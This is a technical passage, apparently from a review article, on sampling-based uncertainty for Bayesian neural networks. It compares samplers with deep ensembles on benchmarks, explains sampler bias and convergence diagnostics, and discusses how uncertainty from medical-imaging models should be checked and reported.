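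| Energy | 2.204 | 1.666 | 2.018 |

They conclude that the minibatch sampler closes the gap if it makes as many passes through the data. This is a fair conclusion for the first two datasets, but on the energy data the minibatch sampler still assigned 17% less density to the true values. SGHMC did considerably worse with the same number of passes, scoring 0.177, 0.145 and 1.063.

### An 11-million-weight classifier and a 22-million-weight transformer

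The larger tests used a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 photographs and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) on Imagenette, a small set of photographs in ten classes. Each method started from eight networks on the first task and four on the second.

| Model | Method | Log predictive density | Accuracy | Area under the risk–coverage curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
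| ResNet-18, 11.2 million weights | Deep ensemble | −0.303 | 90.0% | 0.0161 |
| | Cyclical SGLD | −0.258 | 91.4% | 0.0111 |
| | SGHMC | −0.291 | 91.0% | 0.0127 |
| | Microcanonical, preconditioned | −0.260 | 91.4% | 0.0113 |
| Vision transformer, 22 million weights | Deep ensemble | −0.986 | 76.9% | 0.0645 |
| | Cyclical SGLD | −0.782 | 76.4% | 0.0691 |
| | SGHMC | −0.784 | 75.8% | 0.0758 |
| | Microcanonical, preconditioned | −0.771 | 77.3% | 0.0589 |

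The microcanonical chains gave the right class 4% more probability than the deep ensemble on the ResNet-18 and 24% more on the transformer. On the ResNet-18, cyclical SGLD, a method from 2020, did as well as the microcanonical chains.

The last column matters most to someone who refers uncertain cases to a human. It gives the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the average error rate among the cases kept as one keeps the most confident 10%, then 20%, and so on up to all of them, so lower is better. (Sommer and colleagues expand AURC as the area under the reliability curve, but a failed run with 10% accuracy scored 0.88, close to its error rate, which fits the risk–coverage meaning.) On the ResNet-18, the microcanonical chains' AURC was 30% lower than the deep ensemble's.

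On the transformer, two of the three samplers were less accurate than the deep ensemble and ranked cases less well, but their log predictive density was much better, probably because their probabilities were less extreme. If so, fitting a single temperature might have given the deep ensemble much of the same improvement, but the comparison did not include a recalibrated ensemble.

The gains also depend on tuning. For each sampler, the transformer figures use the tested step size that gave the best log predictive density. The microcanonical sampler did best at 0.15, where it scored −0.771. At 0.10 it scored −0.893, worse than the other two samplers at their best, and at 0.20 it scored −1.059, worse than the deep ensemble.

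On the ResNet-18, the team varied two settings of the version without preconditioning, with one run each. The first controls which steps are erratic enough to reject, and scores ranged from −0.304 to −0.261 as it varied. The second controls how often the step size adapts, and scores ranged from −0.338 to −0.273. The deep ensemble scored −0.303, so a poor choice of either setting can remove the advantage. With no rejection, accuracy fell to 10%, the level of guessing.

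On the ResNet-18, a single microcanonical chain scored −0.355, better than a single trained network (−0.439) but worse than the deep ensemble of eight networks, so the ensemble is still needed.

### Seventy-three million weights and a language model

Paulin and colleagues ran their forward-and-reverse minibatch sampler, whose bias shrinks with the square of the step size, on a CIFAR-10 network with 73 million weights. It had 30 epochs of training and 60 of sampling. The comparison is between one chain and one network, over four runs:

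| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.0150 | 0.548 |
| Averaged weights | 89.4% | 0.0138 | 0.562 |
| One chain | 89.8% | 0.0054 | 0.309 |

The chain's accuracy gain over averaged weights is within the variation between runs, but its calibration gain is clear, with calibration error cut by a factor of 2.6. In the content-moderation benchmark described in the first section, fitting one temperature cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The models and measures differ, so recalibration might not match the chain here, but a fair test of the sampler would compare the two.

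The largest experiment that Sommer and Rügamer list is by Duffield and colleagues (2025), who used SGHMC on 218 million of the 8 billion weights of Llama 3, Meta's language model. They tested whether the model's uncertainty could separate unfamiliar text from familiar text. Uncertainty was higher for a random unfamiliar text than for a random familiar one 95% of the time with SGHMC, compared with 80% with ordinary training. However, the loss on English text was also higher with SGHMC, at 4.40 compared with 4.20. If this is the usual loss per token in nats, the sampled model gave the correct next token 18% less probability.

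That loss might be acceptable when the goal is to detect unusual inputs, but not when it is to predict text as well as possible. The comparison uses ordinary training as its baseline, so it doesn't show how well a deep ensemble would have detected the unfamiliar text.

Sampling can improve text prediction too. In the 2026 study, Sommer and colleagues sampled a model with 10.8 million weights that predicts a modernised Shakespeare one character at a time. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of characters the model is choosing between. With four starting networks, it fell from 4.45 for the deep ensemble to 4.30 with sampling. But SGHMC had a perplexity of 10.9 at ten times its best step size. Sommer and Rügamer call the benefit for open-ended text generation unclear. They expect a larger benefit where a language model acts as a classifier, as in medical triage, because the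 question then has a definite answer.

### Is discretisation bias the smaller error?

Sommer and Rügamer use results like these to argue that researchers worry too much about the Metropolis test. They think that with a reasonably small step size, discretisation bias is usually smaller than the errors from poor starting points and too few samples. They also point out that a chain in such a space stays near where it started, which makes very accurate steps less important. They conclude that research should concentrate on exploring the posterior.

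Paulin and colleagues have some of the most direct evidence for this. On the logistic regression they used to measure bias, they also ran a sampler with a Metropolis test, which needed a step size of 0.00001 to accept 84% of its proposals. Its calibration was essentially the same as that of the unadjusted sampler at a step size of 0.001, which is a hundred times larger. This agrees with the 2021 experiment in which HMC without the test kept its log-likelihood at up to ten times the original step size.

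A logistic regression's posterior has only one peak, however, and one of their network experiments is harder to interpret. They ran SGHMC and its cyclical version on Fashion-MNIST without the penalty that keeps their own chains near a trained network. Both did worse than the confined samplers, given the same starting points and number of epochs. Forty epochs may be too few to explore so large a space, which would support Sommer and Rügamer. But discretisation bias may also be responsible, because the unconfined samplers use a cruder simulation and enter more sharply curved regions, where this bias is larger.

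The step sizes used in practice may also be less cautious than the argument assumes. The 2025 recipe of Sommer and colleagues sets the step size through the energy error $E$, lowering its target from 0.5 to 0.1 during warm-up, whereas Robnik and colleagues would aim for about 0.0003 for a tolerated error of 10%. By their formula, an $E$ of 0.1 gives sampled variances that are 36% too large on a Gaussian posterior with the same variance in every direction. The average error is smaller if the variances differ, and the formula is proved only for HMC and ordinary Langevin dynamics. Still, an error of up to about a third in the variances would be hard to call negligible for someone who needs the posterior itself.

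The claim also leaves out gradient-noise bias. The minibatch results on the energy data show that this bias can lower predictive scores even in a network with fewer than a thousand weights.

### How a wrong posterior can be well calibrated

Several of these papers use calibration as evidence of good uncertainty estimates. But calibration depends on the total spread of the predictions, which can be correct when two errors cancel out.

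Take a linear model that predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with a prior variance of 10 on each weight. In the training data $x_1$ is always 1 and $x_2$ is always zero. Suppose that the data reduce the variance of $w_1$ to 1. A chain that stays near its starting point might cover only 60% of that variance. Suppose also that the gradient noise is as strong as in the earlier SGLD example, with $V = 25$ and a step size of 0.1, which multiplied the variance by 1.67. Treating the two errors as separate factors gives

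$$0.60 \times 1.67 = 1.00.$$

The chain gives exactly the right variance. A 90% prediction interval contains the true value 90% of the time, and the model passes any calibration test.

Making each minibatch four times as large improves the sampler but worsens its calibration. $V$ falls to 6.25 and the inflation to 1.19, so the reported variance is $0.60 \times 1.19 = 0.71$, and the 90% interval contains the true value only 83% of the time. A user who chose settings by calibration would go back to the small minibatches and keep both errors.

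The cancellation also holds only for inputs like the training data. The data don't constrain $w_2$, so its true variance is still 10, and no gradient noise in that direction widens the chain. Suppose the chain has covered a tenth of this variance. At the unfamiliar input $(1, 1)$, the true variance is $1 + 10 = 11$, a standard deviation of 3.3. Even with the small minibatches, the chain's variance is $1 + 1 = 2$, a standard deviation of 1.4. Held-out cases with $x_2 = 0$ would not reveal the problem.

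Such errors are even harder to detect in practice because one observes noisy measurements instead of true values. If the noise has variance 9, the total variance at a familiar input is 10, and the sampler with larger minibatches gives 9.71. Its epistemic variance is 29% too small, but its 90% intervals still cover 89.5% of the measurements. One would need about 14,000 held-out cases for that coverage gap to be twice its standard error.

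A high log predictive density does not guarantee a faithful approximation of the posterior, so Sommer and colleagues consider it alongside other measures of prediction and calibration. Because those measures also use held-out labels, they can reveal poor predictions but may miss errors that cancel each other out.

### Whether the advantage is worth the computation

Robnik and colleagues called the advantage of Bayesian networks controversial, and newer results reduce that doubt but don't remove it. Samplers did better than deep ensembles in most published comparisons but tied or lost in others, and the size of the gain often depended on tuning.

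The comparisons also give the sampler more networks to average. On the ResNet-18, the deep ensemble averages eight networks and each sampler about 800, because every chain keeps a hundred. Sampling takes about as long as training, so the same computing time could have trained a deep ensemble of about 17. The difference is larger at prediction time, when a sampler needs about 800 runs of the network per image and that ensemble needs about 17. Storing the sampler's weights takes about 36 gigabytes, compared with less than one for either ensemble.

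Sommer and Rügamer regard prediction as the main practical obstacle now that sampling is computationally feasible. They advise against keeping only every hundredth network, because the discarded ones contain information that a later step could use. On the ResNet-18, saving the network after each of the 80,000 sampling steps would take 3.6 terabytes. They propose saving most networks to disk and then compressing them into a small set that predicts about as well, possibly with unequal weights. They treat this compression as a research problem, so users currently have to choose between slow predictions and a cruder average.

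Changes to ordinary training can matter more than sampling. Wenzel and colleagues' single ResNet-20, trained with data augmentation, reached 92.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than any of the ResNet-18 samplers, which average the predictions of 800 much larger networks. Accuracy is not the purpose of a Bayesian network, but a hospital choosing a method would consider it along with everything else.

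These comparisons also omit conformal prediction. A user who needs only its coverage guarantee doesn't need a posterior. A sampler could still help by ranking the labels better, which would make the prediction sets smaller. The ResNet-18 and transformer tables don't report set sizes, so they don't show whether this happens.

The case for sampling is stronger when the user needs to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Of the methods that need less compute, only a deep ensemble can also do this, so it is the right baseline for sampling. The Llama experiment is the only one above that tests a sampler directly on unfamiliar inputs, and its baseline was ordinary training rather than a deep ensemble.

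### Chest X-rays

Of these experiments, the closest to an application is one in which Paulin and colleagues trained a network with 870,882 weights to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 5,217 training images and 600 test images, so one percentage point of accuracy corresponds to six test images. They made 64 independent runs and grouped them into ensembles of different sizes. Across this task and two others, Fashion-MNIST and hair colour in photographs of celebrities, they found small gains in accuracy and significant gains in calibration over ensembles with the same number of members.

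The distribution sampled in this experiment differs noticeably from the posterior a doctor might assume. The team enlarged the training set to 47,400 images with random rotations, shifts, crops and brightness changes, and counted each image as a full observation, so each original X-ray counts about nine times. If nine versions of an X-ray carry about as much information as one, this has the same effect as tempering the likelihood at $T = 0.11$. The error bars are then about a third as wide as they should be in the directions that the data determine.

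The penalty that keeps the chain near its starting point makes the samples vary too little in directions where the likelihood is flat. The posterior variance there should equal the prior variance, which is 1 for most weights here, but the penalty adds 50 to the curvature, which reduces the variance to $1/51$, about 2% of what it should be. An X-ray from a different type of machine could depend on those directions, and the sampled networks would then agree with one another far more than draws from the posterior would. The calibration gain on the 600 test images may well be real, but it is not evidence that the uncertainty estimates would be reliable on such a scan.

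All the experiments in this section used stored data with known answers, as did the mammography and retina studies described at the start. No doctors or engineers in these studies acted on a sampler's uncertainty for new cases and later compared it with the outcomes. The results therefore show that warm-started samplers can predict better than deep ensembles on benchmarks, but not how well their uncertainty estimates work in practice, where patients, machines and the share of sick people change over time.

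## Checks to run when the true posterior is unknown

Someone sampling a neural network for a new problem usually has no exact posterior or long HMC run to compare the samples with. Several checks work without either, but each detects only some kinds of error, and a sampler can pass most of them while its uncertainty is badly wrong.

### Halving the step size

Robnik and colleagues recommend running three chains with the same number of steps, one at the chosen step size and two at half that size, and comparing the averages to be reported. A chain with half the step size travels about half as far in the same number of steps, so the two together hold about as many independent samples as the chain at the chosen step size.

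In the earlier Gaussian example, with a true variance of 1 and gradient noise of variance 25, SGLD settles at a variance of 1.667 with a step size of 0.1 and 1.329 with 0.05. The gap is 0.338. If the error is proportional to the step size, halving the step removes half of the error, and subtracting the gap a second time removes the rest:

$$1.329 - 0.338 = 0.99,$$

which is close to the true value.

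This extrapolation works only where the error is nearly linear in the step size. An accurate momentum sampler with exact gradients has an error proportional to the square of the step size. On the same posterior, it settles at 1.333 with a step size of 1 and at 1.067 with 0.5, so the calculation above would give 0.80. Because halving the step removes three quarters of this error, the correction should instead be a third of the gap between the two results, which gives 0.98. A third run at a quarter of the original step size shows which rule applies, because the second gap should be half the first if the error is linear and a quarter of it if the error is quadratic.

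The extrapolation is also unreliable when the error is very large. In the example of estimating a mean from 100,000 measurements, SGLD's variance was 26.7 times the correct value and fell to 13.7 times at half the step size. Extrapolating gives 0.68 times the correct value, because with an error that big, even a slight departure from linearity distorts the result.

With few samples, the test can miss a serious bias. A variance estimated from $n$ independent draws has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$. With 100 draws at each step size, the gap of 0.338 has a standard error of 0.30. Reducing the standard error to half the gap takes about 320 draws at each step size.

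A gap can also come from exploration error. If the chains in the Gaussian example start at the peak and stop after 10 steps, their variances are 1.07 and 0.53, and extrapolation gives −0.01, an impossible variance that suggests the chains are too short. But if all three chains start from the same trained network and settle around it, they will agree whatever the rest of the posterior looks like.

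Comparing chains at two step sizes also fails to detect a sampler that converges to the wrong distribution. Rensmeyer and Niggemann found that adaptive samplers without the correction term stay biased as the step size goes to zero, so chains at two small step sizes give the same wrong variance.

Comparing log-likelihoods may reveal little, because HMC without the Metropolis test kept its log-likelihood at ten times the original step size. A hospital that relies on disagreement between the sampled networks should compare that disagreement, on both familiar and unfamiliar scans.

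### Energy errors

Monitoring the energy error requires no extra chains. Robnik and colleagues adjust the step size until $E$, the variance of the energy error per weight, reaches its target, using a running estimate with a memory of about 50 steps. Under the conditions described earlier, a small $E$ limits the discretisation bias.

The energy error cannot detect other errors. For example, Sommer and colleagues acknowledge that their 2025 recipe also biases the samples by running short chains and starting them from a deep ensemble.

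A minibatch sampler can save compute by calculating the energy before and after a step on the same minibatch. The resulting energy error measures how accurately the sampler followed that minibatch's loss, but not how far that loss was from the loss on the full dataset. In the SGLD example, the variance is 0.67 too large, but the energy error would reflect only the 0.03 that comes from finite steps.

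### Changing the minibatch size

Changing the minibatch size at a fixed step size measures gradient-noise bias. In the Gaussian example, doubling the minibatch halves the noise variance to 12.5, and SGLD's variance falls from 1.667 to 1.346. Subtracting the same difference again gives 1.026, which is exactly the variance with full-data gradients at this step size. The remaining 0.026 above the true variance of 1 is discretisation bias. Together, the half-step and minibatch tests show how much of the asymptotic bias comes from gradient noise and how much from discretisation.

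The effect of minibatch size is less simple for samplers that use gradient noise in other ways. A microcanonical sampler that relies on this noise to change direction turns less often with larger minibatches and may explore more slowly. In preconditioned SGLD, the noise partly hides the effect of the missing correction term, as in the earlier example. Larger minibatches could therefore widen the sampled distribution, which would suggest that the target is wrong. Researchers do not seem to have tested this check on networks whose true posterior is known.

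### R-hat and equivalent weight settings

For long chains, the R-hat statistic of any quantity computed from the weights is approximately

$$\hat R \approx \sqrt{1 + \frac{\text{variance of the chain averages}}{\text{average variance within a chain}}}.$$

At $\hat R = 1.1$, the traditional threshold, the chain averages differ as much as if each chain held only about five independent draws. At 1.01, the stricter threshold now common in statistics, it is about 50. (Izmailov and colleagues leave out the square root, so their 1.1 corresponds to about 1.05 here.)

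Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) show in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* that the traditional R-hat fails, even for simple models, when chains have heavy tails or different variances. For example, two chains with the same average and variances of 0.1 and 1.9 have an R-hat of 1, although they give very different estimates of the uncertainty. Their version uses ranks instead of raw values and fixes both problems.

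R-hat can detect only exploration error. Chains with the same step size and minibatch size have the same asymptotic bias, so they can agree on a wrong distribution.

R-hat is unreliable in both directions when computed on a network's weights. Suppose one chain settles where two hidden neurons have incoming weights of 2 and −1, and a second chain settles where they have −1 and 2, with the outgoing weights swapped to match. The two chains represent the same function, but if each weight has a variance of 0.1 within its chain, R-hat is 6.8. *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that for this reason R-hat on the weights stays far above 1 even after the chain has converged.

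R-hat can also be misleadingly low. In the 2024 study by Sommer and colleagues, weights varied much more within each chain in the deeper hidden layers than in the first layer. High variance within chains lowers R-hat, so averaging R-hat over all the weights can make the whole network appear to have converged when the first layer has not.

Some researchers still use the weight-space version. *Active and transfer learning with partially Bayesian neural networks* (2025), on choosing experiments in chemistry and materials science, found values between 1.0 and 1.1 for 95–99% of the weights, depending on the dataset. It suggests that an automated laboratory could take corrective action if more than 10% of the values fall outside the acceptable range. The check makes more sense for these networks because only some of their weights have a distribution. If the weights on one side of a layer of neurons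 are fixed, swapping two neurons changes the function, so fewer settings of the weights give the same function. But a rule that tolerates 10% could still pass a network whose bad values are all in the first layer.

### Agreement between predictions

Because predictions do not change when neurons swap places, most researchers now compute R-hat on the outputs. *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks* computes it for each test input and tracks the average and several percentiles of these values over time. The percentiles are worth reporting because an average can hide a few inputs on which the chains disagree.

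Diagnostics are often better for a network's outputs than for its weights. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports reasonably good mixing in the outputs of a regression network and generally weaker diagnostics for its weights. Adjusting the sampler improved the weight diagnostics but did not appreciably change the predictions. This supports judging chains by their outputs, at least for inputs like the test data.

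Even so, a high R-hat for predictions is not always bad. Suppose three chains put the probability that a scan is benign at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02 within each chain. R-hat is about 24, but the disagreement is the epistemic uncertainty the user wants to know about. If all three chains had started near the first chain's network, they would probably all have given about 0.95, and R-hat would have been close to 1.

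Sommer and colleagues argue that a diagnostic should not penalise differences between chains. In their experiments, the chains of well-calibrated models differed substantially. R-hat was fairly close to 1.1 when computed on each sample's prediction error, but often considerably worse when computed on its log-likelihood. Sommer and Rügamer warn that diagnostics based on predictions can promote misleading homogeneity. A user who tunes a sampler for a low R-hat may end up with chains that all miss the same regions.

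*Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) computes R-hat on the potential energy, which stays the same when neurons swap places. The values were large by the usual standards, but the paper advises readers not to be overly alarmed, because separate chains seldom converge to the same distribution in Bayesian deep learning. That is probably true, but it means the check can reveal little. Two chains can also have the same energy and make different predictions.

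### Following each chain separately

Sommer and colleagues recommend two checks on individual chains in place of the usual R-hat. The first splits a chain into four consecutive parts and computes R-hat between them, layer by layer. A chain that is still drifting gives a high value, because its later parts have different averages from its earlier ones. Well-performing, calibrated models had values around 1.1 or lower.

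The second check is the cumulative log predictive density. After each new sample, the user averages the predictions of all the chain's samples so far and scores that average on held-out data. When the curve levels off, further samples add little, and the user can stop the chain. A curve that collapses shows the chain has diverged. Plotting the chains' curves together shows which chains are much worse than the others.

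These checks show only that each chain has settled locally. They also cannot detect asymptotic bias, because a chain settles on a biased distribution just as steadily as on the correct one.

Sommer and colleagues also looked at the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that a chain is equivalent to. It was small for the weights even when the models performed well, and it showed no systematic pattern across chains or layers. They concluded that it is not a good measure for networks with many redundant weights.

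No replacement is established yet. In 2026, Sommer and Rügamer still called better convergence diagnostics for networks an open problem. They also said that the field critically needs its own evaluation framework, citing *ELBOing Stein* (2024) by Rønning and colleagues, a paper on a form of variational inference.

### Kinetic and configurational temperature

Momentum samplers allow a more direct check, because the correct distribution of the momentum is known even when the posterior is not. With $d$ weights, momentum $m$ and mass matrix $M$, the kinetic temperature is

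$$\hat T = \frac{m^\top M^{-1} m}{d},$$

and its average should equal the temperature at which the user meant to sample. In the earlier example with a step size of 0.01, noise of variance 25 and friction of 0.5, it would average 1.25 instead of 1, which is exactly the factor by which the variance of the weights is too large. For a network with 270,000 weights, a single reading has a random error of only about 0.3%, so the user would notice at once.

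The check is even more useful for cold posteriors. In the same example, the gradient noise adds 0.25 to the temperature whatever the target, so a chain meant to run at 0.01 would run at 0.26. The check would also have caught the accidental temperatures in early work if someone had compared the readings with 1.

A single average can hide a problem in a small layer, so Wenzel and colleagues checked each group of weights separately. For their film-review network, they tried the sampler with and without preconditioning, and with and without a step size that rises and falls in cycles. The temperatures were accurate only when they used both.

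How well the kinetic temperature detects discretisation bias depends on the simulation scheme. In the accurate scheme that Robnik and colleagues analyse, the momentum has exactly the right distribution on a Gaussian posterior even when the weights spread too widely. At the step size where the weights have a variance of 1.333 instead of 1, the kinetic temperature is still 1. In SGHMC's cruder scheme, some of the error also appears in the momentum.

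The configurational temperature is calculated from the weights as the average of $\theta \cdot \nabla U(\theta)/d$, where $U$ is the negative log posterior, and it should also equal the target temperature. For a single weight with a Gaussian posterior, it is the sampled variance divided by the true variance, so the SGLD chain would have a configurational temperature of 1.667. It is the only one of the two temperatures available for SGLD, which has no momentum. *BNNpriors* (2021), a software library, computes both temperatures and recommends them for detecting a learning rate that is too high or a chain that has not converged. A single reading of the configurational temperature can be negative because $\theta \cdot \nabla U(\theta)$ can be negative.

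Neither temperature shows whether a chain has missed other regions. A chain that samples correctly around one solution passes both checks.

### Kernel Stein discrepancy

Samples from the posterior must satisfy many equations that involve only the slope of the log posterior, which does not depend on the unknown $p(D)$. For a single weight with slope $s(\theta)$, and any smooth function $g$ that does not grow too fast, the average of

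$$g(\theta)\,s(\theta) + g'(\theta)$$

is zero. If the posterior is Gaussian with variance 1, the slope is $-\theta$. Choosing $g(\theta) = \theta$ makes the expression $1 - \theta^2$, and the SGLD samples give an average of −0.667. The configurational temperature uses the same choice of $g$. The kernel Stein discrepancy combines a large family of such functions into one number, by averaging an expression built from the slopes and a similarity measure (the kernel) over all pairs of samples. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only for the exact posterior.

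Staber and Da Veiga (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, tested how useful the number is. They compared 14 methods, including HMC as the reference, on synthetic regression problems with networks of 2,651 to 20,501 weights. For each problem they generated 500 training sets to measure how often a method's 95% intervals contained the outcome, on average over training sets. The table gives some of their results on the first problem, with each method at the settings that brought its coverage closest to 95% and at the settings that made it most accurate. The accuracy measure $Q^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

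| Method | Coverage, best-covered settings | $Q^2$ at those settings | Coverage, most accurate settings | $Q^2$ at those settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | 97% | 0.93 | 71% | 0.96 |
| SGLD with control variates | 94% | about −1,000 | 66% | 0.95 |
| Preconditioned SGLD | 94% | 0.29 | 99% | 0.95 |
| Deep ensemble | 95% | 0.99 | 88% | 0.99 |
| SWAG | 20% | 0.99 | 3% | 0.99 |

SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through, and deep ensembles had among the lowest discrepancies, but SWAG's intervals nearly always missed the target value. The Laplace approximation had the highest discrepancies, between 100,000 and 10 million. Yet its predictions were accurate ($Q^2$ of 0.99) and its intervals were, if anything, too wide, with 99% coverage. Among the stochastic gradient samplers, the smallest step sizes often gave the lowest discrepancies.

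Staber and Da Veiga point to the known weakness that the discrepancy barely changes when samples represent separate regions in the wrong proportions. A calculation for a single Gaussian weight suggests a second weakness. If the kernel is much wider than the spread of the samples, the squared discrepancy is proportional to $(1 - v/s)^2$, where $v$ is the sampled variance and $s$ the true one. This factor is 1 for a sampler that returns the same network every time and for one whose variance is twice the true value, but 16 for one whose variance is five times the true value. The discrepancy therefore penalizes excess spread much more than missing spread, although missing spread is more dangerous for someone who relies on error bars.

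### Simulated data

Simulation-based calibration tests the whole procedure on data generated by a network with known weights. One draws weights from the prior, uses that network to generate labels for some inputs, runs the sampler on the resulting data, and records where the true prediction ranks among the sampled ones. After many repetitions with fresh weights, the ranks should be uniformly distributed. For neural networks, it makes sense to rank predictions instead of weights because different weight settings can give the same predictions.

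Suppose the posterior of a prediction is Gaussian with variance 1. If a sampler's variance is 1.667, its 90% intervals contain the truth 96.6% of the time, and the ranks of the truth among the samples cluster in the middle. If a chain covers only 60% of the variance, its 90% intervals contain the truth 80% of the time, and the ranks pile up at both ends. With 100 repetitions, the standard error of the coverage is 3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect both problems, though the first only just.

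The test can detect all four sources of error, but it requires a hundred sampling runs and so suits small networks. It can also give misleading results. A sampler that ignored the data and returned draws from the prior would pass, because the true weights are also draws from the prior. Starting a chain at the weights that generated the data conceals exploration error. A posterior based on simulated labels may also have a different shape from the one based on real labels.

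Wenzel and colleagues ran a related test, a comparison with HMC on a single generated dataset of 100 points. They settled on a prior scaled to the size of each layer. With a standard deviation of 1 for every weight, the random network gave almost every input the same class, and with 0.05 the labels hardly depended on the inputs. The HMC reference also became less reliable for deeper networks at temperatures below 0.05, where the effective sample size fell from at least 1,800 to about 190 for three layers.

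Another check is whether a method's predictions change with new data as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a model gives scan A an 80% chance of being benign. If A turns out to be benign, the updated model gives scan B a 70% chance of being benign, and if A turns out to be diseased, 45%. Before A's diagnosis is known, the prediction for B must be the weighted average, $0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.45 = 0.65$. Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025) tested properties of this kind on synthetic regression and real image classification. SGLD, variational inference, the Laplace approximation and SWAG all violated them, and also lost information from old data when new data arrived in stages. A failure shows that the samples do not behave like a posterior, but it does not show which error is responsible.

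### Coverage on held-out data

The simplest check is to count how many held-out outcomes fall inside the model's 90% intervals. It uses real data and measures something users care about. But errors in opposite directions can cancel and leave the coverage correct, as the previous section showed.

A sampler can also have correct coverage when its predictions are poor. In Staber and Da Veiga's table, SGLD with control variates had 94% coverage at settings where its predictions were useless, because its intervals were wide enough to contain almost any value.

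A sampler can also come close to its target coverage on a single training set by luck. When Staber and Da Veiga ran SGLD on many training sets from the same source, its coverage varied widely. The average was far below the target, but some runs came close to it. They suggest estimating this variation with the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on training sets resampled from the original one. They also found that most methods had more trouble reaching the target on test inputs outside the range of the training data.

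Coverage may not show whether a sampler has converged. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) compared NUTS, which converged, with newer samplers that mixed slowly and that the paper does not claim fully converged. On a network with 752 weights, 90% intervals from NUTS contained 91% of held-out outcomes, and those from three of the newer samplers contained 89% to 91%, with a standard error of two to three percentage points. Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues (2019) had argued in *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* that a chain that has not converged can still give a valuable predictive distribution. This is reassuring for users who need only predictions on familiar inputs.

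Held-out scores cannot replace checks on the posterior itself. *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (2019) describes cases where log-likelihood and prediction error fail to separate good approximations from poor ones. In another example, Deshpande and colleagues fitted a straight line to 100 points using a model that wrongly assumed constant noise. The exact posterior put the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability. Widening the approximation raised its log predictive density on test data, and the version with the highest score put the slope between −0.29 and 1.99. An analyst who chose the approximation by its score would have concluded that the data did not establish any relationship.

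### Which check detects which error

The table's entries for the two temperatures and the Stein discrepancy apply when the user computes the slopes from the prior and likelihood they intend to report. If those slopes include data augmentation, for example, neither the temperatures nor the Stein discrepancy will detect its effect.

| Check | Discretisation bias | Gradient-noise bias | Exploration error | Altered target |
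|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-step test | Yes | Yes | Only while chains are still spreading | No |
| Energy-error monitoring | Yes, averaged over directions | No | No | No |
| Larger minibatches | No | Yes | No | Sometimes, for adaptive samplers |
| R-hat of weights | No | No | Unreliable | No |
| R-hat of predictions | No | No | Only if chains reach different functions | No |
| R-hat within a chain, cumulative log predictive density | No | No | Drift within a chain | No |
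| Kinetic temperature | Depends on the scheme | Yes | No | Wrong temperature |
| Configurational temperature | Yes | Yes | Too little spread around one solution | Wrong temperature or missing correction term |
| Kernel Stein discrepancy | Yes | Yes | Weakly | Wrong temperature or missing correction term |
| Simulation-based calibration | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless chains start at the true weights | Yes |
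| Coverage on held-out data | Net effect only | Net effect only | Net effect only | Net effect only |

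## How to document a sampler's bias

Different users of a network's uncertainty need different information from the checks above. An engineer who decides which scans go to a doctor needs to know how well the uncertainty ranks cases, how far off the probabilities near the threshold might be, and which changes to the system would make the threshold invalid. An auditor needs enough detail to repeat the analysis, including the settings that failed. The doctor who sees the prediction has only a few seconds, and needs a sentence or two on what the uncertainty estimate means and which kinds of scan it hasn't been tested on.

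### What existing standards cover

Metrology, the science of measurement, has had rules for reporting uncertainty since the 1990s. The standard text is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) by the JCGM, a joint committee of international standards bodies. The JCGM asks for a complete list of the components of uncertainty, with the method behind each number. It suggests that authors ask themselves whether someone could later update the result with new information. It also expects them to correct every known bias that matters, and discourages widening the error bar instead.

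A distribution from SGLD that is too wide does not necessarily err on the safe side, because gradient noise does not widen it in the directions that matter for a scan from an unfamiliar camera, where a wide error bar would be most useful.

The metrologists' rules don't fit samplers perfectly. If a thermometer reads half a degree too high, one subtracts half a degree, but a sampler's bias often affects the error bar itself. The JCGM treats doubt about an error bar separately. An analyst who judges a standard deviation to be reliable to within about 25% assigns it $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.25)^{-2} = 8$ degrees of freedom, which widens a 95% interval from 1.96 to 2.31 standard deviations on either side. This works when the error could go either way, but not when its direction is known.

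The 2017 leaflet *Treatment of an observed bias*, from the European chemical measurement network Eurachem, advises laboratories to ignore a negligible bias and to remove a larger one by changing the method. If they cannot remove it, they may correct for it only if they can determine its size reliably and the correction reduces the overall uncertainty. For a sampler, changing the method means using smaller steps or larger minibatches, and correcting means extrapolating from the half-step test.

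The earlier Gaussian example shows why the condition on reliability matters. The true variance is 1, SGLD's variance at the smaller of the two step sizes is 1.33, and extrapolation gives 0.99. With 100 independent draws at each step size, the extrapolated value has a standard error of 0.44. The uncorrected value has a typical error of 0.38, counting both bias and random error, so the correction slightly increases the error. With 400 draws at each step size, the correction reduces the typical error from 0.34 to 0.22.

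*Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* (Kruschke, 2021) sets out six steps for reporting a Bayesian analysis, from explaining the model to making the analysis reproducible. The steps include giving evidence that the chains have converged and are long enough. Kruschke recommends the equivalent of at least 10,000 independent draws for stable limits of a highest-density interval, the range that contains the most probable values. By comparison, the ResNet-18 samplers described earlier kept 800 networks.

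Another item asks analysts who use something other than Markov chain Monte Carlo to report any approximations in their method. SGLD is a Markov chain method, so this item doesn't apply to it, and its chains can pass every convergence test while settling on the wrong distribution. Extending the item to any sampler without a Metropolis test would cover SGLD, but analysts might still not report the approximations. In a review of 99 applied Bayesian analyses that Kruschke cites, 57% did not report checking for convergence and 56% did not report the settings of the prior.

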